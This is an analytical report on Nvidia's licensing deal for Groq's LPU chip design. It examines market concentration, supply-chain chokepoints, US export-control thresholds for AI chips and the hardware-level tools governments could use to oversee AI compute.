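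Nvidia ended 2025 with almost the same share as a year earlier. Google gained share, mostly from AMD. AMD sold only slightly more computing power in the last quarter of 2025 than a year before, while the total more than doubled. Amazon's share also appears to have fallen, but the evidence for this is less reliable. Amazon's sales in that quarter were 388,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's January data but 221,000 in Voronoi's, and Epoch is less confident in its Amazon estimates than in any others.

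Google has probably kept its one-fifth share of the market since then. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that shipments of TPUs through Broadcom, which arranges their production, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is about 2.5 times what Google obtained a year earlier, but Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the whole market is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Nvidia's share in 2026 is harder to estimate because the company had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

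Most of Epoch's estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They cover chips delivered to customers, including some not yet installed in a data centre. They leave out the much smaller number of chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, as well as chips from start-ups such as Groq and Cerebras.

Nobody can cleanly separate inference from training in these figures, because the same GPU can do both. Epoch's estimates of what the leading developers use also combine the two. Peak calculation speed is also a poor guide to inference performance. A Groq 3 LPU counts as 0.6 of an H100 because it has about 60% of the peak speed, although it reads its memory more than 40 times as fast. Epoch AI now has a separate Inference Performance Index because inference performance can improve much more than raw speed suggests, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026)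 in *The Epoch Brief*. The shares in the table cover AI computing power of every kind, so a designer's share of inference could be quite different.

### What Groq's share adds to the index

Competition authorities usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones. For the last quarter of 2025:

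65.5² + 21.6² + 5.0² + 4.9² + 2.9² ≈ 4,800

Under the merger guidelines that the FTC and the Justice Department published in 2023, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. In such a market, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points.

If two firms with shares a and b merge, their contribution to the index rises from a² + b² to (a + b)², an increase of 2ab.

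Groq's share has to be estimated from its electricity use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's data-centre capacity at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and its share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15%. If other companies' chips used about as much power for the same computing, the world total was between 13 and 19 gigawatts. Groq's cloud had 54 megawatts in August 2026, or 0.3% to 0.4% of that total. Groq's share at the time of the deal was probably lower, because its figure is from eight months after OpenAI's and it was expanding.

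With the higher estimate, a full merger of Nvidia and Groq would have raised the index by about 52 points:

2 × 65.5 × 0.4 ≈ 52

An increase of 52 points is about 1% of the total. The index rose about ten times as much between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, partly because of conflicting estimates for Amazon. Even 52 points overstates the effect of the actual deal, since Groq kept its existing chips and customers.

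A narrower definition of the market would raise the figure. If inference takes half of all compute, and Groq's chips do nothing else, its share of inference was up to 0.8% and the increase would be about 105 points. An authority might instead count only chips that any customer outside China can buy, leaving out Google, Amazon and Huawei. Nvidia would have had 93% of sales and AMD the rest, and adding Groq would again raise the index by about 105 points. Both results are just above the 100-point threshold, but they come from figures chosen to make Groq look large, so an authority that relied on current shares alone would have a weak case.

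### The rival Groq might have become

Under the 2023 guidelines, regulators can object to a merger not only because of current market shares but also because it would remove a likely future entrant from a concentrated market or help a dominant firm entrench its position. Economists and lawyers call this a loss of potential competition. The argument is that a dominant firm has most to gain from buying a rival while the rival is still small, when market shares do not yet show the threat.

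The same algebra shows how large such a loss can be. Suppose Groq had grown to a share of s, taking all of it from Nvidia, which has a share of a. The index would have fallen by 2s(a − s). If Groq had reached 10%, that is:

2 × 10 × 55.5 = 1,110

A one-in-twenty chance of that outcome has an expected effect of about 55 points, slightly more than the entire immediate effect. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how likely Groq was to succeed.

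Some evidence suggests that Groq had a real chance of competing. OpenAI had considered its chips before the deal, and Nvidia was willing to pay at least $17 billion for the technology and the team. Nvidia also plans to keep developing the LPU. ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA* describes plans for a second version in 2027 that can use Nvidia's own 4-bit number format, which would roughly halve the share of the chip's scarce memory that a model's weights take up. A third version in 2028 would use NVLink. These plans suggest that Nvidia doesn't consider the design a dead end.

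ServeTheHome also reports that Nvidia has stopped promoting Rubin CPX, its own inference chip, which it announced in September 2025. Nvidia has not cancelled the chip, but when asked about it, its representatives said the company was concentrating on LPUs. ServeTheHome describes the two designs as alternatives, and if they were, the deal may have left customers with one fewer option. But Nvidia presented the CPX as a chip for processing long inputs, whereas the LPU helps to generate the answer. Nvidia's shift away from the CPX is therefore weak evidence of lost competition, though the difference between the chips does suggest that Nvidia had nothing of its own quite like the LPU.

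Most of the evidence against Groq's chances concerns scale. To reach 10% of sales in the last quarter of 2025 on Epoch's measure, Groq would have had to sell about 750,000 Groq 3 LPUs in three months, enough to fill nearly 3,000 of Nvidia's LPX racks. A fraction of those sales would have been enough to matter in inference, where fast memory is more important than arithmetic speed. But Groq had raised only about $3.3 billion in nearly ten years, and no similar start-up had won a significant share of the market.

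A one-in-twenty chance is plausible for a company with a competitive chip, $750 million of new money and interest from the world's best-known AI developer. But there is no good way to check this estimate, and a court would want a higher chance, since US judges have generally asked whether the rival would probably have become a significant competitor.

Nvidia's deal with Enfabrica raises a different concern. Enfabrica sold no processors, but as an independent company it could have sold its networking technology to Nvidia's rivals. The effect is probably modest, because Broadcom and others also sell networking chips.

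### Large buyers with their own chips

Nvidia's best defence is that its biggest customers can design chips themselves. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip owners attributes around half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips in 2023–2025 to Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. All but Oracle have their own chip programmes. If Nvidia raises its prices or lets its products fall behind, these companies can move some of their work to their own designs, which puts pressure on Nvidia that a start-up could not.

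Google has gone furthest with its own chips. It held roughly 5 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, almost 4 million of them from TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. It now also supplies TPUs to other companies on a large scale, and Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* notes that it will provide Anthropic with up to a million. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026) reports that Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, told investors in September 2026 that Google's TPU sales were twice those of its nearest rival among the large cloud companies.

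Amazon also sells outside companies access to its chips. According to Peake, Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips. The two companies aimed to bring another gigawatt of Trainium capacity into service during 2026. Anthropic therefore uses chips from three competing designers, Google, Amazon and Nvidia.

AMD sells to anyone, and OpenAI and Meta have each committed to 6 gigawatts of its chips, more than a hundred times the size of Groq's network. But these commitments are spread over several years, and AMD's flat sales in 2025 are a reason for caution. Much depends on its new MI450. According to *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Morgan, 2026), AMD is among the first to use TSMC's newest 2-nanometre process, so it takes on more of the manufacturing risk, as Nvidia did with an earlier process.

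Among the start-ups, Cerebras is in the strongest position. It makes a single processor from a whole wafer of silicon, the disc that a factory normally cuts into many chips, and like Groq it keeps a model's weights in SRAM. Cerebras now runs some of OpenAI's inference. OpenAI's talks with Groq ended after the deal, but it has since found another supplier of very fast chips, which weakens the senators' best example. d-Matrix and Rebellions also remain independent, although Rebellions' next chip will work inside Nvidia's racks. In China, Huawei's main competitor is Cambricon, which Epoch AI has recently begun to track.

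The remaining competition helps large customers more than small ones. A developer the size of Anthropic can use competing offers from several chip designers to negotiate better terms. A smaller company can rent TPUs or Trainium chips, but only from a cloud company that may compete with it in AI models. If it wants to own hardware, its practical choice is usually Nvidia or AMD.

The loss of Groq is most likely to matter in very fast inference, which is a narrower field than inference in general. Peake counts four kinds of AI chip that have won real deployment: the GPUs of Nvidia and AMD, the similar designs of Google and Amazon, Cerebras' wafer-sized processor, and Groq's LPU. Only the last two keep a model's weights in SRAM. Before the deal, independent start-ups offered both, and now Nvidia controls the development of one. Customers still have two suppliers of this type of chip, since Nvidia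 had none of its own, but Cerebras has to compete with a company that can sell LPUs and GPUs together.

### The chokepoints behind the chip designers

Governments can also influence compute at the stages before and after design. The table gives the index for each stage, using the OECD's market shares for all but design. For example, SK Hynix has over half of HBM sales and two other large makers have the rest, so the index for HBM cannot be much below 50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750.

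| Stage | Approximate index | Supplier for Nvidia's GPUs | Supplier for the Groq 3 LPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography for the newest chips | 10,000 | ASML | ASML |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | At least 8,100 | TSMC | Samsung |
| High-bandwidth memory | At least 3,750 | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Not needed |
| Design | 4,800 | Nvidia | Groq until December 2025, then Nvidia |

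Chip design is much less concentrated than lithography or advanced fabrication, and it is the only one of these stages that the deals changed. ASML's monopoly, TSMC's lead and the small group of HBM makers are unchanged, so any policy that works through these companies still involves the same number of them.

Nvidia's larger rivals give buyers a choice of designer but little relief from these bottlenecks, because TSMC makes their chips too. Broadcom orders Google's TPUs from TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip sales. TSMC also makes AMD's GPUs, and both designs need HBM. Cerebras also relies on TSMC, though its chips don't use HBM.

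TSMC's capacity is scarce enough that its decisions affect which chip designers can grow. Its customers try to reserve production early, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked in July 2026 that their forecasts are each true but not true when added together. TSMC therefore makes its own judgement of how much to build. A start-up with no record of large orders is badly placed to compete for this capacity, so Samsung was a sensible choice for Groq. TSMC is now adding $100 billion to its American investment, bringing the total to $265 billion, and will build four more plants in Arizona. These plants will put more advanced production under American jurisdiction, but they will not add a second supplier.

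### Would an independent Groq have loosened control over compute?

If Groq had succeeded, it would have supplied inference compute that relied on neither TSMC nor the HBM makers. Customers would have had an alternative when those companies were short of capacity. If a government had tried to limit AI by restricting HBM or TSMC's output, Groq could still have physically made its chips, though whether export rules would have covered them is a separate question.

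The gap would have had limits. Samsung's 4-nanometre process uses ASML's machines, and Samsung is one of very few companies that can make such chips. The LPU also replaces HBM with another scarce input, factory capacity. At one byte per weight, the most compact format that the current LPU supports, a trillion-weight model fits in the HBM of a few GPUs but fills about 2,000 LPUs. Groq would therefore have needed a great deal of Samsung's capacity to serve large models to many users. The racks also contain ordinary memory, most of which comes from the same three companies that make HBM. Groq would have moved part of the bottleneck from Taiwan to South Korea, but governments would still have had only a few companies to deal with.

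Bringing the LPU under Nvidia concentrates control over chip design, but it may ease manufacturing limits. Nvidia has the money and customers to order far more LPUs than Groq could have, and each one adds computing power without using a TSMC wafer. A regulator that estimated the world's AI capacity by counting HBM or TSMC's output would therefore miss more of it than before. Asking Nvidia for its sales would now capture more than before, because Nvidia could report both its GPUs and new LPUs.

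The way Nvidia sells the LPU has the opposite effect. Groq ran whole models on LPUs alone, but Nvidia sells them as an addition to Rubin GPUs, which do need TSMC and HBM, so a customer who follows Nvidia's design still depends on both. The planned switch to NVLink in 2028 could tie the two products more closely together. Groq's own cloud, the main place where LPUs still work by themselves, is also due to install Nvidia's combined systems.

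Nvidia can now decide how far the LPU develops as an alternative to chips that depend on TSMC and HBM. It could sell LPUs as standalone systems, keep them as an accessory to its GPUs, or move later versions to TSMC. An independent Groq would have had a strong commercial reason to sell standalone systems, since it had no GPUs to sell. Nvidia earns most of its money from GPUs, so it has much less reason to help customers do without them.

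## What do the deals change for export controls?

US export controls covered Groq's chips, called LPUs, before Nvidia licensed the design, and they cover the new LPUs on the same terms. The controls depend mainly on how fast a chip calculates, where it is going and who will use it. The deal therefore changed the LPU's commercial prospects abroad much more than its legal position. It also drew attention to a weakness in the controls, which do not count the type of memory that gives the LPU its speed.

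### How the rules measure a chip

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), or BIS, controls AI chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of the computation in running an AI model. Manufacturers count this as two operations, so the formula includes a 2 to match their published speeds. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip with a published speed of 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one with a speed of 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

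BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimetres. This measure catches small chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. A chip with 2,000 TPP on 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, which puts it in the stricter category despite its modest speed.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
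| Stricter (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less strict (3A090.b) | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Less strict (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Below 4,800 TPP, these limits apply only to chips that companies design or market for data centres. An exporter needs a licence to send a controlled chip to China, to other countries under a US arms embargo, and to some others that the US government considers a security or proliferation risk. An exporter also needs one to supply a company headquartered in an embargoed country, wherever that company takes delivery.

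### The January 2026 route to China

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began judging applications to export some advanced chips to China case by case, instead of starting from a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies this change to chips with less than 21,000 TPP (total processing performance) and less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory (DRAM) bandwidth, and gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

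The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. The total TPP of a product that it sends to China may not exceed half the total it has shipped to US customers. The buyer must not be a military user and must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test every shipment.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. A chip that goes straight from an Asian factory to China still faces the presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore brings its H200s to the United States first and pays the government 25% of the revenue when they arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026).

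Case-by-case review has not meant automatic approval. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips companies had asked to send. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which both appear on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The department added some buyers to that list only after BIS had approved their licences.

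### Does the Groq 3 LPU qualify?

Nvidia rates the Groq 3 LPU at 1.2 petaflops, or 1,200 trillion operations a second, on 8-bit numbers:

1,200 × 8 = 9,600 TPP

The LPU's TPP, calculated from its advertised speed, is 9,600. This is twice the 4,800 threshold, so the chip needs a licence for China, but less than half the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review. The calculation is not an official classification, and the figure would be higher if the chip had a higher TPP at another bit length. But even if it handled 16-bit numbers as fast as 8-bit ones, which would be unusual, its TPP would be 19,200, still below the limit.

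For comparison, Nvidia rates the H200, the chip BIS mainly had in mind, at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

| | Limit for case-by-case review | Groq 3 LPU | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 21,000 | 9,600 | 15,832 |
| DRAM bandwidth | 6,500 GB/s | Ordinary memory only | 4,800 GB/s |
| Speed of reading the model's weights | None | 150,000 GB/s, from SRAM | 4,800 GB/s, from HBM |
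| Capacity of that memory | None | 0.5 GB | 141 GB |

The LPU reads its main memory 31 times as fast as the H200 and 23 times as fast as the DRAM limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second allows. The limit does not apply because BIS defines DRAM bandwidth as the speed of data moving between a processor and DRAM chips, and the LPU's SRAM is part of the processor. The racks do contain some ordinary DRAM, but it is much slower than HBM and would not bring an LPU near the limit.

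The BIS definition counts HBM beside the processor, ordinary memory elsewhere on the board, and remote memory if the exporter has not already counted that connection among the chip's links to other chips, but it leaves out SRAM. That gap would be awkward to close because every modern processor has some SRAM, which a GPU uses as fast temporary storage. A limit on SRAM speed would have to distinguish that use from a design that keeps a whole model in SRAM.

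BIS's summary of the rule could still exclude the LPU from case-by-case review. It restricts that review to chips that were "commercially available in the United States" when BIS published the rule, and Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPU two months later. The amended regulation contains no such condition, and a court would normally give the regulation more weight than its summary. BIS could still refuse an application on this ground, because it has discretion over every case.

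The 50% cap matters more in practice. When Nvidia announced the LPU in March, it had sold none to American customers, so its allowance for China was zero. The allowance can grow now that the chip is in full production.

### Two reports of LPUs for China, and two denials

In *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market* (17 March 2026), Nellis and Cherney cited two sources who said Nvidia was preparing LPUs for Chinese customers. One source said the chips were neither downgraded nor made specially for China, but that Nvidia could adapt them to work with other systems. Nvidia would need to do that because it designed the LPU to work alongside its Rubin GPUs, which it cannot sell in China. The same source expected the chip to be available in May. Two days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the report "totally false".

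The story resurfaced on 20 August, when The Information, a technology news site, cited two Nvidia employees who said that small shipments would begin by the end of the year and that several Chinese customers had already placed orders. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*, the employees said Nvidia had left the chip unchanged because it already complied with US rules. They said Nvidia had instead rewritten the software that divides work between GPU and LPU so that the LPU could run alongside processors available in China.

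Nvidia again rejected the report, but in narrower terms. Huang had dismissed the whole story in March. In August, a spokesperson said the company had "no LPU sales in the China market today" and was not planning a version made for Chinese customers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia denies report it is rolling out China AI chip by year-end* (2026). Nvidia could later sell its standard LPU in China without contradicting that statement, and both news reports described an unmodified chip.

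The reports rest on anonymous sources, and the March report was wrong at least about timing, since Nvidia had sold no LPUs in China by August. The employees claim that the chip complies with US rules, but at 9,600 TPP it does so only in the sense that Nvidia may apply for a licence with some chance of getting one.

A US licence would not guarantee sales either. Chinese officials blocked purchases of an earlier Nvidia chip, the H20, in 2025. The US government approved sales of the H200 to a limited group of Chinese companies in May 2026, but by August deliveries had only recently begun. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in a quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Huang had said in May that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei.

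The LPU would nevertheless be particularly attractive in China because it offers fast inference without HBM. BIS controls HBM as a product in its own right, so Chinese chip designers have trouble importing it. However, the LPU's small memory reduces its appeal, and Baidu and Huawei make their own inference chips.

### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can avoid import rules by renting chips in a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts this. Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country.

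Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP. It applies to one data centre or to several that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's chips between linked sites. For the Groq 3 LPU:

12,000,000 ÷ 9,600 = 1,250 LPUs

1,250 ÷ 256 ≈ 4.9 racks

Four full racks stay under the limit, but a fifth would exceed it. Four racks have 512 gigabytes of SRAM, just enough for the 500 gigabytes of weights in Kimi K2.6. An overseas data centre could therefore run one copy of a trillion-weight model very fast for a Chinese customer without reaching the limit, if it used only LPUs. Nvidia's standard design adds Rubin GPUs, whose TPP counts towards the same total, so a data centre using that design would reach the limit with fewer LPUs.

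The rule also requires a data centre operator to get a licence if it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, even if it bought its chips lawfully for another purpose. Operators already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

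This matters to Groq's cloud business, which has data centres outside the United States. A chip seller has to know who its buyers are, but a cloud company near the threshold must also know who owns its customers and how much computing power they use. The November rule is therefore more relevant to Groq's remaining business than the thresholds for individual chips are.

### Does TPP understate inference capacity?

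TPP measures arithmetic speed, but memory speed matters more when a chip generates an answer. The table compares an LPU system and an H200 system that have the same TPP and would both be at the November limit.

| At 12,000,000 TPP | Groq 3 LPUs | H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1,250 | About 758 |
| Combined speed of reading weights | 187,500 TB/s | About 3,640 TB/s |
| Combined memory for weights | 625 GB | About 107,000 GB |
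| Copies of Kimi K2.6 that fit | 1 | Over 200 |

The LPUs read memory about 50 times as fast as the H200s, but the H200s have about 170 times as much memory. TPP therefore understates how quickly an LPU system can answer one user. It does not clearly understate the system's total throughput, because the H200s can run many copies of the model and let hundreds of users share each read of the weights.

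Sharing works less well for agents, whose long records use up GPU memory and time. In Epoch AI's model, longer inputs cut the output of Nvidia's newest chips 40-fold without changing their TPP, so TPP can overstate what GPUs deliver in such work. LPUs alone have little SRAM to spare for long records. LPUs and GPUs together could do much more inference than an all-GPU system with the same TPP, but Nvidia has published no test showing how much more.

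BIS has faced this problem before. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP below the export limits. It had about a sixth of the H200's computing power, but its HBM bandwidth was 4,000 gigabytes a second, almost as high as the H200's. The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. The DRAM limit in the January rule also accounts for memory bandwidth, but only for chips that keep their weights in DRAM.

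TPP remains a reasonable measure for limiting the total volume of AI work, and the November threshold would restrict a large LPU service as well as a GPU one. TPP is a poor measure for limiting speed, for example if a government wanted to limit how fast an agent could act. A rule for that purpose would need to measure how quickly a system produces tokens on a standard model.

### What changed when Nvidia took over the design

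Groq already needed a licence to sell its LPU in China before its deal with Nvidia, because the first-generation chip had a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000. That figure follows from Groq's rating of 750 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers.

The rules also cover the technology for developing controlled chips. Groq kept its designs and may license them to others, but it would need an export licence from BIS before sharing them with a Chinese company, even under a deal like Nvidia's. The non-exclusive licence therefore creates no new legal route for the designs to reach China.

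The 50% cap gives Nvidia an advantage that Groq lacked. If Nvidia sold 1,000 LPX racks to American customers, it could apply to send up to 500 racks, or 128,000 LPUs, to China. Groq's allowance would have been small, because it ran many of its chips in its own cloud and those would probably not have counted as shipments to customers. Nvidia's allowance should grow quickly if its American sales do, and DIGITIMES reports interest in the new system from OpenAI, Meta and xAI.

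Nvidia already has Chinese customers, experience with the licensing process and a wide range of software that Chinese developers know, all of which a small company would have found hard to acquire. The deal has therefore made large exports of LPUs to China more realistic, although BIS or Beijing can still block them.

The other licence-and-hire deals matter less for export controls. Enfabrica's networking technology affects how well chips work together, which TPP does not measure. The January rule requires exporters to state how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, but it does not limit that speed. The model companies licensed software, not chips. In November, BIS removed its export category for AI model weights, which it had created under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and never enforced.

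### Would a Korean chip designer escape US rules?

The South Korean company Rebellions held talks with Nvidia before agreeing a partnership. LeMagIT's *Puces IA : Nvidia se rapproche de Rebellions, l'étoile montante coréenne* (2026) attributes the company's success abroad to its freedom from US quotas, and predicts that it would lose this advantage if Nvidia bought it. If that were right, each foreign designer that Nvidia took over would bring more of the world's chips under US control.

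The claim is mostly wrong for powerful chips, because US jurisdiction does not depend on the designer's nationality. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad is subject to US export controls if it was made with certain American technology or software, or in a factory that relies on equipment derived from American technology. For advanced computing, the rule covers chips that reach the TPP and density thresholds. Samsung and TSMC both use American equipment, so the rule covers such chips when either company makes them for a Korean designer. In 2023 the advanced computing part of the rule applied only to chips bound for a limited group of countries. BIS later extended it to the whole world, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this scope in November even though it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

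A chip reaches 4,800 TPP at about 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, less than a third of the H200's speed at that bit length. A much slower data-centre chip would struggle to compete with Nvidia's. Rebellions might stay below the threshold with a small, cheap chip, but the density test would catch many of those too.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rule partly through chip factories. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for foundries and for the companies that package and test chips. If the designer is not on BIS's approved or authorised list, a foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres. The foundry can overcome this presumption, for example with evidence about the finished chip. These checks make it harder for a designer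 to understate a chip's performance, or for a Chinese company to order through a foreign subsidiary.

The November rule narrows those options for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. South Korea is not one of them, so Rebellions keeps more options than a designer in Singapore or Malaysia would.

Rebellions' legal position is in some ways worse than Nvidia's. If it sent a chip above the threshold from South Korea to China, BIS would apply the presumption of denial, because the January policy covers only exports from the United States. Rebellions could bring its chips to America first, as Nvidia does with the H200, but the amount it could then export to China would depend on its American sales. A purchase by Nvidia might therefore have made it easier to sell Rebellions' chips in China.

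The claim about quotas is also out of date, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put many countries under a worldwide licensing system. Neither Rebellions nor Nvidia needs a licence to sell in Japan, where Rebellions has customers. The licence requirement does apply to both companies in Saudi Arabia, another of Rebellions' markets.

LeMagIT's argument is somewhat persuasive on commercial grounds, because a buyer that worries about American politics might prefer a Korean supplier even if the same export rules apply. Korean ownership also gives Seoul a say in what the company does. But the United States can pressure a foreign designer through the factories that make its chips, and it has threatened import restrictions and tighter export rules against countries that tolerate evasion. This leverage comes from the foundries' use of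 American equipment, which no licence-and-hire deal has changed.

Rebellions' agreement with Nvidia may tie the company more closely to US rules than its choice of foundry does. Its R200 processor would go into racks that use Nvidia's connections and rack design, and some of those parts could themselves fall under US export controls. Under the November rule, an American item covered by the remote-access controls remains covered after a company builds it into a foreign product, however small its share of the product's value. Selling a Korean processor in an Nvidia-based rack could therefore require US permission even where selling the processor alone would not.

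## Does a more dominant chip supplier make oversight easier or harder?

Nvidia's dominance makes rules about chips easier to apply but harder to pass. A government can apply a rule to most of the world's AI chips by dealing with one company. But officials rely on Nvidia for much of the information they need to write the rule, and Nvidia has often argued for weaker ones. The Groq deal strengthened both effects only slightly, since it added at most 0.4 percentage points to Nvidia's share of AI computing power.

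The main oversight tools depend on chip designers to very different degrees.

| Tool | What it does | Status in December 2026 | Does it need the chip designer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute thresholds | Place duties on developers of models that took more than a set amount of compute to train | Part of EU and Californian law; the US federal version ended in January 2025 | No |
| Cloud reporting and customer checks | Make cloud companies find out who rents their chips | Partly in force, through the November 2026 export rule | No, though the designer influences which cloud companies get chips |
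| Location verification | Checks that a chip is where its owner says it is | Nvidia requires it of some foreign customers; Congress is considering a bill | Yes |
| Remote limits and off switches | Slow or stop a chip, or restrict what it can do | No US law requires them, and Nvidia opposes them | Yes |

### Training-compute thresholds

Training-compute thresholds use the size of a training run as a rough sign of how capable, and therefore how risky, a model may be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules, according to The Next Web. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of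 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Developers do the counting. They can multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reached. For 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 35% of their peak:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8,640,000 × 0.35 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵

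This run would exceed the EU threshold but not California's. Every number comes from the developer's records or the chip's published specification, so a regulator can check the result without Nvidia's help, and a deal between two chip designers does not affect the calculation.

The shift towards inference, however, makes these thresholds a less reliable guide to what a model can do. A developer can get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question, and that compute doesn't count towards the training total. Suppose two companies each train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and one lets its model use a hundred times as much compute per answer. Both models fall on the same side of California's threshold, although one may solve much harder problems. Barnett and Scher list the implications of this trend among their open research questions. The trend began before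 the Groq deal and would have continued without it. An independent Groq, whose whole business was fast inference, might even have sped it up.

### Cloud companies and their customers

A cloud company knows who rents its chips, how many they rent and for how long. It can often recognise a large training run without looking at the customer's data, because few other jobs occupy 10,000 chips for three months. A government can therefore require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report unusually large jobs.

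The US Commerce Department proposed such a system for foreign customers in January 2024. Its reporting requirement relied on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked a year later. The November 2026 export rule has a narrower purpose but a similar effect, because large operators must now know who owns their customers.

A regulator doesn't need the chip designer's cooperation to question the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, whether they use Nvidia's chips or their own. The designer has more influence over neoclouds, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia reviews a neocloud before selling to it, and that review may be the only check on the company before its chips arrive.

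Groq is now a neocloud itself, so it is more relevant to this kind of oversight than it was as a chip designer.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification has advanced further than any other oversight tool since the Groq deal. In the usual proposal, a server at a known place sends a message to a chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 4-millisecond round trip covers at most 800 kilometres, and the chip must be within 400 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away.

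A smuggler can only delay a chip's reply, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but not closer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports making such checks compulsory, says they can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and need only a software update. That is accurate enough to tell Singapore from China but would be less useful near a Chinese border.

The designer has to take part because the server must confirm that the reply came from a particular chip, and only the designer can vouch for the key inside it. Nvidia already does this through Fleet Intelligence, optional software for monitoring large numbers of GPUs that it announced in December 2025 and has since made generally available. Nvidia says a small program on the customer's computer sends data about the chips to its cloud service, which also checks cryptographically that the chips match Nvidia's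 records. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a version that used signal delays to indicate which country a chip was in.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia began requiring neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to prove where their GPUs are, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. This is the best evidence that a dominant supplier can make oversight easier, because one company's decision put a check into data centres in many countries without a treaty or a new law.

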